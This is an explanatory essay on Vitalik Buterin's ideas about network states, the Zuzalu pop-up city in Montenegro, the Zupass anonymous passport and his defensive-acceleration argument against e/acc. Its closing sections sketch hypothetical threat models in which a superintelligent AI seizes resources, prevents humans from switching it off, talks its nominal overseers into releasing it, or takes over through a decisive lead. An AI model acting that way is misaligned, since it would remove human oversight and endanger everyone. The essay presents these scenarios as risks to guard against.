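# Vitalik Buterin, Zuzalu and the d/acc view of special jurisdictions

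## Network states and Buterin's 2022 assessment

A network state is a proposed kind of political community that starts online, buys land in several countries and eventually wins diplomatic recognition from an existing government. Balaji Srinivasan, a cryptocurrency investor who once worked at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, set out the idea in his book *The Network State*, released on 4 July 2022. Nine days later Vitalik Buterin published a long review, *What do I think about network states?* Buterin is a co-founder of Ethereum, a blockchain (a ledger shared by many computers, with no central operator) on which people can run programs as well as make payments. He supported network states, but with changes that made his version quite different from Srinivasan's.

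### Network states, charter cities and special economic zones

Srinivasan's short definition of a network state is a "highly aligned online community with a capacity for collective ..." that crowdfunds territory and eventually gains recognition. Buterin thought people of almost any politics could accept this definition. The long definition, which Srinivasan explains clause by clause in the chapter *On Network States* of *The Network State*, is more opinionated. It adds a "moral innovation" (a principle that members think good and the rest of the world thinks bad, or the reverse), a recognized founder, a built-in cryptocurrency, a virtual capital and a blockchain census that proves the size of the community's population, income and property.

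In Srinivasan's scheme, a network state has to develop in stages. It starts as a "startup society", an online community with larger ambitions. It becomes a "network union" once its members can act together, and a "network archipelago" once they own buildings around the world. The last step is recognition by an existing government, which Srinivasan compares to a company's listing on a stock exchange. As a rough guide, he suggests that a community with 100,000 people, ten million square metres of land and over ten billion dollars of annual income would begin to look worthy of recognition.

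Network states are easy to confuse with two older ideas, special economic zones and charter cities. In a special economic zone, such as the famous one in Shenzhen, China, a government relaxes particular rules, usually on tax, customs and investment, to attract business. A charter city goes further. The host country grants a new city a founding legal document that lets it write much of its own commercial law and run its own institutions, while the host normally keeps control of defence and foreign policy. Both kinds of special zone begin with a piece of land and a government's permission. Srinivasan reverses the order in *The Network State*, with the slogan "cloud first, land last". The land a network state eventually acquires is spread across many places, partly because an invader can seize a community that has a single physical capital.

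Two of Srinivasan's own examples show that the difference is smaller in practice than in the definitions. One is "Keto Kosher", a sugar-free society whose members organize online, buy apartment buildings and gyms, perhaps later whole small towns, and ban sugar and processed food at the border. Buterin, who said he would like to live there, pointed out that it needs neither diplomatic recognition nor political autonomy. The benefit to members is convenience, since they no longer have to research every restaurant.

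The other example is a medical zone free of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that approves medicines. Its members want something that the law forbids, and Srinivasan says they need a full network state with diplomatic recognition. But both of the routes he describes depend on existing governments. Abroad, the community would operate under the protection of a friendly national regulator, such as Malta's. In the United States, a governor would declare a "sanctuary state" that declined to enforce FDA rules. Either way, the zone would get its law from its host, so it looks much more like a charter city than a new country.

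### Three reasons to want different rules

Buterin found the lifestyle communities appealing, but he wrote that the "truly interesting stuff" was the chance to organize in ways that existing regulation rules out. He distinguished three goals.

One purpose of such zones is to let people live by priorities that the mainstream does not share. A zone might permit public nudity or more psychoactive drugs, or trade some safety for convenience. Buterin thought a side benefit was that people may tolerate stricter rules at home if they know another zone allows what their own forbids.

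A zone could also use better institutions to serve the same priorities as everyone else. It could tax pollution instead of regulating specific behaviour, or replace licences and prior approval with mandatory liability insurance, under which an activity may go ahead only if an insurer agrees to pay for the harm it causes. Buterin was excited that a small zone could test new political ideas like these. Normally an idea has to win a public argument before anyone tries it, and the ideas that win arguments are often not the ones that work.

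The last goal is to push against regulatory caution by making it more likely that some jurisdiction will allow any given thing. Buterin's target was institutional bioethics, which in his view treats twenty deaths in a failed experiment as a tragedy and 200,000 deaths from slow approval of medicines and vaccines as a statistic. He admitted that this goal raises a harder moral question than the other two, because if everything is legal somewhere, someone can build the thing that kills everybody. The question is whether to fear that invention more than paralysis under something close to a global authoritarian government.

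"I'm generally in the first camp," he answered. He worried that both China and the West would settle into low-growth conservatism, and that future surveillance technology could lock the whole world into a terrible political order. He sided with the cautious in "specific areas" but named only one, unfriendly AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human survival or welfare. Although he made this exception jokingly and in half a sentence, it limits the third goal where the stakes are highest.

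### Founders, the poor and the limits of leaving

Buterin listed four worries about Srinivasan's vision, and his answers to them are of very uneven strength.

Buterin also objected to the founder's power. He argued that central control suits a small project but becomes frightening in a very large one, and contrasted Mark Zuckerberg running a startup with Zuckerberg running a company with billions of users. Srinivasan's safeguard is exit, meaning that members who dislike the founder's decisions can leave and start a rival society. Buterin replied that network effects undermine this safeguard, since a community that everyone else has joined is hard to leave. Srinivasan partly concedes the point in *The Network State*, where he says the argument from exit gets "trickier" for a company as hard to avoid as Google. He sets this aside as an edge case, but it is hardly one for a community that hopes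 to become a country. Buterin wanted a constitutional guarantee that power passes to the members as the community grows.

Buterin had much less to offer people who are not wealthy. He found 42 countries with visas for digital nomads and noted that a rich person can buy a second passport for a few hundred thousand dollars. Most Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar, can use neither option. This bothered him because he thought group exit could be the most humane remedy for oppression, better than sanctions or invasion, if somebody would take the people in. He wrote of a solution, "Honestly, I don't see one." Network states in poor countries might attract rich newcomers who help the local economy, but they would not help people who want to leave. He saw only ordinary political work to loosen immigration laws as a way to help them.

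The third worry came from Russia's invasion of Ukraine that February. The economics writer Noah Smith had argued that people who flee a failing great power will have nowhere to run, because its rivals can reach them anywhere. Buterin considered the counter-argument that Putin would have had no army if Russians had also been in the habit of leaving. He did not trust it, because free societies might teach their citizens to leave while centralized states demanded loyalty and conquered the free societies. He proposed no remedy for this danger.

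### Harm that crosses borders

The fourth worry, about negative externalities, is the most relevant to zones for risky technology. A negative externality is a harm to people who neither took part in an activity nor agreed to it. Buterin asked whether the case for a hundred lightly regulated laboratories around the world depends on such harms being small.

He considered the question in light of the vulnerable world hypothesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in 2019. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. According to the hypothesis, if research continues long enough, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world changes its present condition, in which governments cannot reliably stop small groups from acting, states cannot reliably coordinate, and people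 have very varied motives. In Buterin's paraphrase, a few crazy people gain the power to kill millions, and preventing this might require authoritarian global surveillance. Network states would weaken both policing and coordination, so anyone who accepts the hypothesis has a strong reason to oppose them.

Buterin granted that a world of network states could not feasibly ban gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a virus more infectious or more deadly. It could still deploy defensive technologies such as good air filters, far-UVC light (a band of ultraviolet that inactivates germs in the air), early outbreak detection, and a pipeline for developing and delivering vaccines very quickly. These measures are attractive because they need little agreement between jurisdictions. An air filter in a school works the same regardless of who released the virus or which laws they were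 under. Buterin later built d/acc, his programme for favouring defensive technologies, around this idea.

But Buterin wrote that no defensive technology would stop an unfriendly superintelligent AI (one that far exceeds human ability across all fields) from killing everyone. He also thought it unrealistic to rely on defence alone against lesser dangers. States would still have to cooperate to ban some things, such as slaughterbots, small autonomous drones that hunt and kill people. So network states might have more sovereignty than today's intentional communities, but "their sovereignty is not absolute".

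This limit is real but vague, because Buterin did not explain who would decide what a zone may not do, or how anyone would enforce the decision on a zone that disagreed. The only ban he mentioned concerns a weapon. He proposed none for AI research, although he had just named superintelligent AI as the case that defence cannot handle.

Near the end he wrote that he wanted more experiments that accept higher risk, provided "the people taking those risks consent to it". He did not apply this test to Srinivasan's examples, but the results are fairly clear. The FDA-free zone largely passes, because a patient who knowingly takes an unapproved drug bears most of the danger. A laboratory that enhances viruses fails, because it also endangers its neighbours and everyone beyond them. A project that might create unfriendly AI, as Buterin describes it, fails even more clearly.

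### The amendments, and Srinivasan's response

One of the three changes Buterin proposed was a guarantee against permanent founder control, which he called "exit-to-community". Members' input would automatically count for more at each stage of growth. He mentioned Próspera, a special zone in Honduras whose charter lets residents change anything by majority vote once they number 100,000, but he wanted something more gradual than that single drastic option.

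His second change was to drop "coin-driven" governance, in which votes go to whoever holds the most tokens. He considered it plutocratic and easy to attack, and preferred giving each person one voting credential.

Under the third, a network state could give outsiders a say by committing to reserve, for instance, 20% of its votes for randomly chosen residents of its host city or country. Buterin drew this idea from decision theory, in which two AI programs that can read each other's source code could each verify that the other will not cheat, and so cooperate where humans would fail to. A community whose governance rules run publicly as code could make a similar commitment, and host countries could reward communities that did.

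The scheme is an ingenious way to handle local harms such as noise, rents or pollution, but it does much less to address the worry about global externalities. A fifth of the votes can be outvoted, and people in the host country do not represent people elsewhere, who would also catch the virus.

Srinivasan responded cheerfully. As Levin reported in *Buterin Likes the Idea of 'Network States' Built Around the Blockchain*, he tweeted that the concept was "flexible enough to accommodate these proposed edits" and was "a toolbox rather than a manifesto". That is true of his short definition, but harder to reconcile with the chapter in which he removes parts of the long definition one at a time, including the founder and the cryptocurrency, to show how the idea fails without each. Srinivasan would let founders decide whether and when to share power, while Buterin wanted to take that choice away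 from them, and the tweet does not resolve that disagreement.

### From one concept to four

Buterin's plans were more modest than those in the book. In *Vitalik on Starting New Countries, Upgrading Ethereum, and Improving Yourself* (2023), an episode of The Network State Podcast, Srinivasan asked him what new country he would start. Buterin said he would start with a city inside an existing country with good enough laws, because seeking sovereignty is very difficult and brings diplomatic risks that people running a small project don't want. Weeks later he opened Zuzalu, a two-month experiment in Montenegro.

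By 2024, Buterin no longer treated the field as one thing. *Network sovereignties are at least four different concepts in one category* divides it by who comes and what they need from their hosts. He wrote the essay for *New Network Sovereignties*, an online symposium run by the Global Governance Programme at the European University Institute. BlockchainGov, a research project that co-organized the symposium, announced the essay in its May newsletter. The essay refers to Zuzalu as last year's project, which dates it to 2024.

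| Kind | Who comes | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Free city-state | Entrepreneurs in unusual businesses | Legal autonomy or exemptions, infrastructure |
| Satellite town | Remote workers and families | Low costs, good urban design, a major city nearby |
| Exiles | People escaping other countries | Visas and a welcome |
| Nomads | Mostly young people, working and learning | Company that shares their interests |

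Only the free city-state needs much legal autonomy, and Buterin named biotech as the field that would most clearly benefit from it. He recalled that enthusiasts ten or twenty years earlier had wanted as much autonomy as they could get, then discovered that countries will not give it up. Now they ask for the specific exemptions their projects need. He thought people talked too little about the host country's main risk, which is damage to its reputation. A community might present itself as something mild, drift into something else and leave the host to answer for it abroad. His remedy was to agree on clear rules in advance.

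The essay also returns to one of the worries Buterin could not answer in 2022. A community could apply for a fixed number of visa slots as a group, and the host could vet the group's public record instead of each applicant. That might make entry easier for people with weak passports if they belong to a community that a government trusts. The essay does not discuss global externalities, however. Buterin comes closest when he notes that misconduct in a zone may bring foreign disapproval on its host, but this gives the host a reason to be careful only if other countries notice in time.

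Nathan Schneider, a media scholar at the University of Colorado Boulder, joined the symposium after him. In *Notes on old religion for new network sovereigns*, he observed that religions are already transnational bodies with shared commitments, land in many countries and their own governments. He was far harsher than Buterin on the role of the founder in Srinivasan's proposal, which he likened to that of a monarch modelled on a tech chief executive, and he expected rich investors to capture the crowdfunding. He agreed with Buterin that blockchains might let scattered people coordinate better than churches ever did, but feared "petty fiefdoms whose only accountability, if any, is the option to exit".

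The history Schneider draws on is relevant to two of Buterin's problems. Monks under the Rule of Saint Benedict elect their abbot and then vow to obey him, and Schneider credits this mixture, along with shared belief, for monasteries that have outlived their founders by centuries. The Catholic Church also found a way to contain experiments, by letting Franciscans and Dominicans try a new form of life only after the pope had approved their rules. Buterin's limited sovereignty needs a similar authority that can refuse a zone permission before it begins. The closest equivalent in his scheme is the host country, which may have invited the zone in for the money.

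## Zuzalu and the pop-up city

A pop-up city is a temporary settlement, typically of a few hundred people who share some interests and live together for a month or two. Buterin's first was Zuzalu, which ran from 25 March to 25 May 2023 at a resort in Luštica Bay, on the coast of Montenegro. He felt discussion of network states had stayed theoretical for too long, and he wanted to see what happened when people from several online communities lived together.

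Buterin chose Zuzalu's size and length to fill a gap between hacker houses and conferences. As he explained in *Why I Built Zuzalu* (2023), hacker houses, where programmers live and work together, can last for years but hold only ten or twenty people, while conferences attract thousands but end within a week. Zuzalu, with two hundred people for two months, was much larger than a hacker house and much longer than a conference, but a small team could still organize it. A pop-up city is also much easier to set up than a special zone. It needs no change in the law, because its residents are legally visitors who have rented apartments near each other.

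### How Zuzalu worked

Four people started work that January. Luštica Bay is normally expensive, but they got a much lower price by renting about a hundred apartments at once, in months when the resort is usually empty. Buterin also paid a substantial part of the costs, according to the non-profit Lifespan Research Institute's *Vitalik Buterin Exclusive Interview*, recorded at Zuzalu. Subsidies allowed many people who were not rich to come.

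About a dozen inviters each suggested people from their own circles. The team also circulated an application form among Ethereum developers, longevity and biotech researchers, and European rationalists (a community devoted to reasoning better). Buterin said in the Green Pill podcast episode *Let a Thousand Societies Bloom with Vitalik Buterin* (2026) that the team accepted most of the inviters' suggestions. The team wanted to keep out opportunists who would come to promote projects or look for investments.

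Reports of Zuzalu's size vary, mostly because they count different things. Buterin's figure of 200 is roughly the number of residents at one time. AKASHA, a foundation that builds social software and sent two staff members, counted 823 people in the main Telegram chat by 23 May, including everyone who had passed through. *Longevity enthusiasts want to create their own independent state* (Hamzelou, 2023) gives a figure of around 780, which probably also includes short-term visitors.

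The organizers planned only the basics. They arranged a healthy breakfast at a local restaurant, budgeted at $15 per person a day and modelled on the diet of Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur famous for trying to reverse his own ageing. They also built a dome for events and set up a meeting room that any resident could book. Residents started most of the other activities, including morning cold plunges, group cooking and karaoke.

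Some activities at Zuzalu worked better than others. Six weeks in, Buterin told Mark Lutter in an interview published by the Charter Cities Institute that an activity's success could depend on having one dedicated champion. Cold plunges had one, but food did not. He also regretted giving each week a single theme, such as synthetic biology or cryptography. Residents got a week of difficult cryptography and then forgot it, whereas universities teach courses in parallel because people learn better when lessons are spread out.

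### How Zupass proved residence without revealing identity

Zuzalu also had its own digital passport, Zupass, built by the cryptography group 0xPARC. An ordinary membership card shows who its holder is. Zupass could show that someone was a resident without revealing which one, by means of a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement while disclosing nothing beyond its truth. It worked as follows:

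1. A resident's device created a private key, which stayed secret, and a matching public key.
2. The public key went into a public registry of residents.
3. To sign in to an application, the device computed a proof that it held the private key for one of the public keys in the registry.
4. The application checked the proof against the registry. It learned that the user was a resident, but not which key the user held.

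The registry check relies on a Merkle proof. A hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint, combines the keys in pairs, then the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint represents the whole registry. To show that a key belongs to the registry, a device needs only the neighbouring fingerprints on the path from that key to the final fingerprint. For 200 keys, eight neighbouring fingerprints are enough. The zero-knowledge proof then hides the path, which would otherwise identify the key.

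Anonymous voting also needs a safeguard against one person voting many times. 0xPARC's *What's Possible With the Zuzalu Passport?* (2023), a note from the first week, proposed attaching a "nullifier" to each vote, a code that depends on the voter's private key and the particular poll. If someone votes twice, the code repeats and the application can reject the second vote, but nobody can trace the code to a person. Residents later used Zupass for polls and for an anonymous message board resembling Twitter, where, Buterin said, people sometimes asked "spicy questions".

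The cryptography hides a writer's key, but in a small community what they write can still identify them. Residents also had to trust whoever ran the registry, because that person could create fake voters by adding fake keys. Buterin himself objected that 200 people who mostly recognize each other have little need for formal systems.

Zupass is arguably still Zuzalu's most concrete success. Buterin wrote that it began as clunky hackathon software and became more usable than many years-old blockchain applications because its developers lived among its users. About ten months later, its application for Gitcoin funding put the number of users at nearly 10,000. *Behind Zupass* (Liu, 2024) describes its later use at several Ethereum conferences.

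### Zuzalu and Montenegrin law

Zuzalu appears to have operated under ordinary Montenegrin law, though some residents wanted different rules for a future settlement. On a Zuzalu planning page, *Longevity Jurisdiction Innovation Zone*, the track's organizers complained that a gene therapy could take 15 years to win approval, and hoped to "plant the seeds" of a sovereign zone for longevity research. Hamzelou found people who wanted to avoid the traditional clinical trial process and were considering Rhode Island as a location.

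The organizer Laurence Ion said that some later versions of Zuzalu would "hopefully get clearance from existing states" for a zone with some regulatory autonomy, according to *Zuzalu*, an attendee's report published by the Lifespan Research Institute. This suggests that the original Zuzalu had no such autonomy.

The government was friendly. It had given Buterin citizenship on his first visit, in 2022, and had discussed a possible cryptocurrency law with him. Prime minister Dritan Abazović and former finance minister Milojko Spajić joined him on a panel on 15 May. The Government of Montenegro's *Abazović to speak at the conference on innovations and blockchain technologies* (2023) presents the event as a way to attract innovative companies and contains nothing about special rules for Zuzalu.

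Even the wider cryptocurrency law made slow progress. RFE/RL's *Montenegro's Crypto Dream Is Hanging In The Balance* reported that the country still had no such law after Spajić became prime minister that October, and that the finance ministry could not say when one would pass. The law would have applied to the whole country anyway.

### What Buterin, residents and reporters made of it

That October, Buterin concluded that the format worked. People were willing to come, almost everyone reported enjoying it, and over two months they stopped treating the stay as a break from their normal lives. In a poll, no resident said they would refuse to come to a second Zuzalu. The poll is weaker evidence than it seems, because the organizers ran it about a week and a half in, among people they had selected and in many cases subsidized.

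Buterin said that no country supplied more than a third of the participants, and that the largest groups came from the United States and China. But they were mostly young, about a third were already digital nomads, and the few families with children stayed only a few days. He described those without money as "still quite elite" in their social connections. Ethereum people dominated, as is likely when a founder recruits through friends, and Buterin told Lutter that the longevity side was weaker because he had never been a full member of that community.

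Nobody considered running Zuzalu as a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a body whose members make decisions through programs on a blockchain. Buterin thought the community was too small for that, too short-lived, or both. He had also refused to issue a coin and discouraged an official core team, so that nobody could claim a permanent right to run things. That may have prevented a formal hierarchy, but he was still the founder, main sponsor and best-known participant.

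Residents' accounts are mostly positive. The Lifespan writer loved the lack of small talk and happened to meet Buterin within half an hour of arriving. But he saw misunderstandings bring well-meaning people "to the brink of explosion", and expected conflict to become a bigger problem in a larger or longer settlement. AKASHA's staff found that communication was split between a noisy Telegram group and various Discord chats.

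Journalists paid more attention to the politics. *May Days in Montenegro* (2023), in The Battleground, doubted that cryptocurrency could rebuild an "economically fragile state" and noted that the supposedly secret venue became public when politicians tweeted from it. In *Meet Me in the Eternal City*, for The Atlantic, Tiffany (2024) described speakers inside the dome pitching new societies. One proposed private cities in which citizens are customers and an operator and a small board make every important decision. Another wanted to attract residents with high IQs. Tiffany concluded that the people behind such projects want "a future that belongs to them alone".

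Tiffany came for the days devoted to new cities and network states, when outside speakers arrived and, by Buterin's account, things became hectic. Her report is so better evidence about the movement that Zuzalu hosted than about ordinary life there. But she does identify a real problem, which is that a gathering can be open and egalitarian among its members while many of them plan societies that would be neither.

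Buterin thought Zuzalu failed to provide a clear next step. He wondered whether it would remain niche, since very few people move to another country without a push as strong as war. He thought it might come to resemble a mix of university, monastery and nomad hub, which is very different from Srinivasan's plan for a new kind of state.

### The successors and what they taught him

At the end of 2023 Buterin decided against a central Zuzalu organization and encouraged others to start their own versions. He reviewed the results in his essay *Let a thousand societies bloom* (17 December 2025). He still recommended that a pop-up have about 200 people, enough for subcultures to form, and last one to two months. He thought a good one should feel like "a college at 25% intensity", with agreed times when no events happen.

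Cost was a persistent problem because short rentals are expensive and newcomers negotiate badly in a place they don't know. Edge City, a Zuzalu successor that regularly organizes pop-ups, was "not cheap to attend", although Buterin had heard that it now brought in more cash than it spent. ShanhaiWoo impressed him most for trying to build a distinctive culture. But it stayed in one place for only 40 days, so its decorations were often made of paper and cardboard.

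Zuzalu's residents also formed only shallow ties with locals. Buterin argued that if only a few people anywhere share a niche interest, a country of one to five million will contain hardly any of them, and Montenegro has only about 600,000 people. Residents did visit a local university, as UDG's *Zuzalu Workshop with world-leading innovators* records, but he now thinks real ties require returning to a place for years. He also suggests inviting members of the country's diaspora.

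Buterin also noticed that Zuzalu's successors tended to drop both new forms of governance and the search for legal autonomy. He thought this made sense for pop-ups, because anyone unhappy with the organizers can start a rival event, and few legal reforms would be useful to people who leave after 30 days. In 2022 he had criticized Srinivasan for relying on people's ability to leave in this way, but the two positions are compatible because a one-month event is easy to leave.

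Vitalia, an important exception, opened around the start of 2024 as a two-month pop-up for longevity enthusiasts in Próspera, the special zone in Honduras. In July a New Republic reporter found it still advertising drug research free of American regulation (*The Island Where People Go to Cheat Death*). It later split in two, and one successor, Infinita, has since expanded into the United States. According to *Montana's plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward*, a company under Infinita's umbrella is behind a board that will review applications to offer experimental treatments in that state.

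Interest in legal autonomy faded among groups that had little use for it but survived among those working on medicine. Buterin had expected this during Zuzalu, when he told Lifespan that a biotech community could not move every two months because its equipment is too heavy and persuading even one government to change its rules is hard.

His larger worry was that pop-ups were becoming shorter, smaller and more generic, until they were just more conferences. He now favours permanent "hubs". 4seas, in the Thai city of Chiang Mai, had two by December 2025, one in the city and one on a mountain. In the January 2026 podcast, he said that visiting pop-ups were using its space. He fears that hubs, too, will decline into "glorified coworking spaces". They would also revive the problem of founders' power, because leaving a permanent home is much harder than skipping next year's event.

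### Can such communities renew culture?

Buterin wants hubs because he hopes they will support "tribes", communities that develop their own culture. He thinks cultures don't improve well when leaders impose changes, when people merely preserve traditions, or when everyone chooses alone. A community can build its surroundings around goals that one person cannot easily achieve, such as clean air, healthy restaurants or shared limits on technology, and let others judge the results. He thinks a hub outside an existing city needs more than a hundred people but far fewer than a million. His favourite example is Longyearbyen, an Arctic town whose 2,600 people support a school, a hospital and about ten restaurants.

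The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Cultural Variety Is Crazy Hard To Fix* that this is far too little. Small groups can vary in shallow parts of culture, such as food and clothing, but deep parts, such as attitudes to family, fertility, war and democracy, usually vary only between much larger groups. It is also hard to tell which cultural change caused which result, so deep culture improves mainly through natural selection among whole ways of life. This requires many groups that resist outside influence and keep their children in the group for generations. Hanson thinks most of Buterin's examples are much too open to do this, and that even a hundred times as many would not be enough.

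Hanson has the stronger argument on deep culture. A settlement where families stay for a few days cannot show whether children will keep its way of life, and a permanent building only partly fixes that. Their goals are also incompatible. Buterin said on the podcast that it is healthy for a small core to live in a place full-time while others come and go, whereas Hanson's groups would have to discourage this. But Buterin's goals are more modest than solving the problem Hanson poses. He expects a world "somewhat more dynamic", in which most people never join a tribe. Small communities could plausibly improve habits of diet, exercise and learning without changing anyone's views on fertility.

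Hanson would rather see Buterin promote experiments in governance, where it is easier to learn what works, and then use better governance to repair culture. He admits this is a long shot. Most of Zuzalu's successors have also abandoned governance experiments of this kind. A serious test would need people who stay long enough to experience the results of their decisions and who would lose something by leaving, so a permanent hub or a special zone would suit it much better than a pop-up city.

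## Defensive acceleration and its dispute with e/acc

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the view that people should speed up technological progress, including AI, with as little restriction as possible. Buterin answered it in his essay *My techno-optimism*, published on 27 November 2023, six months after Zuzalu closed. He called his own view d/acc, which favors speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without giving more power to a central authority. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential.

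### What accelerationists want

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm where Srinivasan once worked, had published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" a month earlier. Andreessen rejects what he sees as an ideology of stagnation and expects markets to produce a much better future. He also argues that slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI would have prevented.

The e/acc movement began in 2022 among a few mostly pseudonymous writers, the best known being the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote as "Beff Jezos". Their early statement of principles is stranger than the manifesto. They treat growth as almost a law of physics, in which civilizations naturally find and use ever more energy, and they say they have no particular loyalty to biological forms of intelligence.

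Buterin describes e/acc as an appreciation of the huge benefits of technology and a wish to have more of them sooner, and he largely shares both. His summary leaves out the movement's lack of special loyalty to biological life, which matters to the dispute because someone with that view could in principle count the replacement of humans by AI as progress. Buterin, who calls humans "the brightest star" in the known universe, thinks such a replacement would be close to the worst thing that could happen.

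### Buterin's argument

Buterin starts by siding with the accelerationists. A chart of life expectancy over the last century shows dips for the two world wars, the Spanish flu and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward, but the overall rise is much larger. He concludes that delaying progress by even a decade does enormous harm. He also worries about slowing down a single sector, because sectors depend on each other.

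He then argues that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels became cheap because decades of concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and companies and governments to fund the research. Accelerationists tend to credit progress to a "techno-capital machine", in which markets and invention drive each other. Buterin thinks that people chose these improvements, and that maximizing profit would not have produced them automatically. The solar example supports a slightly weaker claim, since profit-seeking companies made the panels, though in a market that public concern had changed.

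Buterin thinks caution matters most with AI. He concedes that pessimists about earlier inventions were almost always wrong, but argues that AI, unlike the printing press, is a new kind of mind that might surpass humans as humans surpassed monkeys. The danger comes from what AI researchers call instrumental convergence. A superintelligent AI could achieve almost any goal more easily with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off, so it would have a reason to take resources from humans and remove them as a threat. Buterin calls this speculative, but notes that machine learning researchers surveyed in 2022 put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5–10% on average.

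Buterin is uneasy even about a superintelligent AI that is friendly to people. When he asked for examples of an attractive future with such AI, the most common answer was Iain Banks's Culture novels, where humans live long and comfortable lives while AIs called Minds make the important decisions. He thought these humans were little more than pets. He argued that keeping humans formally in charge would not help for long, because a person who was legally the slave of an eight-year-old could probably talk the child into signing a release.

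Buterin's other great fear is concentrated power. Old empires could not watch everyone, so a regime's opponents could always regroup somewhere distant. OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin worried that similar technology would let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, control a whole country. Replacing soldiers with robots would also remove the people who might refuse an order.

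These two fears make many plans for safe AI unattractive, because such plans give a small group extreme power and rely on it to behave well. Buterin ran nine small polls asking whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolized for ten years by a company, a government or an international body. A majority chose delay in all nine. People who answer Buterin's polls don't represent the general public, but the results suggest that an AI monopoly would be unpopular even among people who like technology.

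Buterin looked for protection that does not need a trusted ruler, and found it in places where defence is easy. Mountains helped Switzerland keep a very decentralized democracy, whereas the open Eurasian steppe produced the opposite. Technology can also make defence easier. Effective altruists already used the term "differential technology development" for advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Buterin added an emphasis on democracy and dispersed power.

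He also had a practical reason to prefer defence to punishment. Gitcoin runs funding rounds for public projects, with a formula that favours projects with many small donors. Buterin once proposed letting people pay to take money away from projects they thought harmful, and many people hated the idea. He concluded that communities handle harms far worse than they handle benefits. With good defences, communities have to make fewer judgements about harm. If vaccines arrive quickly, for example, there is less need to go after people who spread a disease.

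### Four kinds of defence

Physical defence includes missile shields, but Buterin thinks resilient infrastructure is more underrated. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than the blast and initial radiation, so a town that can feed and power itself is much safer. As an example of resilient infrastructure, he cites Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine connected after Russia's invasion.

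For biological defence, he had proposed early detection and fast vaccines in 2022, and he later set a target for them: people around the world should have an open-source vaccine within a month of a pandemic's start, perhaps as a nasal spray they can take themselves. Balvi, a fund that grew out of a windfall of Shiba Inu cryptocurrency in 2021, pays for such work and requires its projects to be open source.

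Buterin divides digital defence according to how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. He uses "cyber defence" for protection against attacks where agreement is easy, such as someone breaking into your cryptocurrency wallet. One example is the secure chip in many phones, which runs a tiny separate operating system that can stay safe even if the rest of the phone is hacked. The privacy-preserving proofs in Zupass are another.

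People often disagree about who is spreading misinformation, so information defence needs a different approach. Community Notes, which adds corrections to Twitter posts, favours notes that users across the political spectrum approve, rather than the most popular ones. Buterin acknowledged "shoehorning" some of these tools into the category of defence, since they mainly help well-meaning people reach agreement.

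### Agreement and disagreement with e/acc

Buterin agrees with e/acc most clearly about medicine. He repeats his 2022 complaint about slow approval, this time naming the FDA, and cites delays to Covid tests, Covid vaccines and malaria vaccines.

Buterin is much less comfortable with e/acc's enthusiasm for weapons. American weapons were helping to defend Ukraine in 2023, but being enthusiastic about military technology in general means believing that the strongest power will reliably be on the right side. He asked whether an e/acc supporter had to be "an America maximalist".

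He nevertheless told accelerationists that d/acc was "a subspecies of e/acc", only more selective. That description understates the disagreement. In the same essay he wondered whether an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research, perhaps with exceptions for biomedical AI, might be more popular than licensing a few companies to do it. An accelerationist could accept extra money for air filters without changing much else, but could hardly accept such a ban.

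In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin explained d/acc by removing one part at a time. Without the defensive part, it becomes decentralized e/acc. This may prevent one group from ruling the world, but if attack is easier than defence, there is a constant danger of catastrophe, or of a self-appointed protector who never gives up power. It also does nothing to stop AIs from disempowering humanity as a whole.

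Without decentralization, the authority that provides safety can itself be the source of danger. Buterin's example is Covid. He wrote that research funded by several governments may have caused the pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

Buterin argues that defence without acceleration amounts to slowing progress or growth, which gives up large benefits and is unstable in a free world because whoever cheats most gets ahead. He accepts that restraint can work for a while, as it has with nuclear weapons. His point about cheating is good, but it applies just as much to a pause in AI development, including the one he proposes later in the same essay.

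### Dual use, money and the problem of a single try

One objection to d/acc is that many technologies serve both attack and defence. Buterin grants that any classification will be imperfect and that a technology's role may change over time. But he compares "defensive" to "freedom", a word people find useful even though they argue about whether high taxes reduce freedom or increase it. That is a fair reply for air filters or secure phones, where the unclear cases are at the edges. It works less well for AI, because a general-purpose model that can find a security flaw can help both those who want to fix it and those who want to exploit it. The outcome then depends on who has access and who acts first, so the category of "defensive technology" is of little help.

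Markets may also fail to fund defence. Clean air in a public building benefits everyone who enters, including people who paid nothing. Buterin's commitment to decentralization makes funding harder, since many business models depend on controlling something that others need. He wants new ways to fund public goods. His latest proposal is deep funding, in which jurors answer small comparative questions, such as which of two software projects contributed more to a third. People are much better at these than at questions about total value. In one study, participants offered about $80 to save birds whether the number of birds was 2,000 or 200,000.

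Anyone can then enter an AI model that estimates the comparisons the jurors had no time to make, and the mechanism combines the models to best fit the jurors' answers. This is a clever way to divide money, and it suits open-source software, where it is usually clear which project depends on which. But it does not raise any money. Balvi exists because of a windfall, so others cannot copy how it was funded.

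Superintelligent AI poses a harder problem, because humanity may get only one try. Societies usually improve their defences after an attack, but nobody can learn from an attack that kills everyone. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Buterin explained how a small lead might become decisive. If two AIs grow exponentially at the same rate, one that is 10% ahead stays 10% ahead, but if growth is faster than exponential, so that a more capable AI also grows at a higher rate, the percentage gap widens. In the worst case, a sudden discovery lets whoever makes it find all the other improvements first and take over.

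This is also why he doubts the common libertarian answer of having many companies build many AIs that keep each other in check. Ethereum's developers wanted no single program to run most of their network, and the share of the leading one, Prysm, fell from over 70% to under 45%, but that took deliberate effort by people. Buterin argued that once AIs are more powerful than humans, there would be no outside force to restore the balance.

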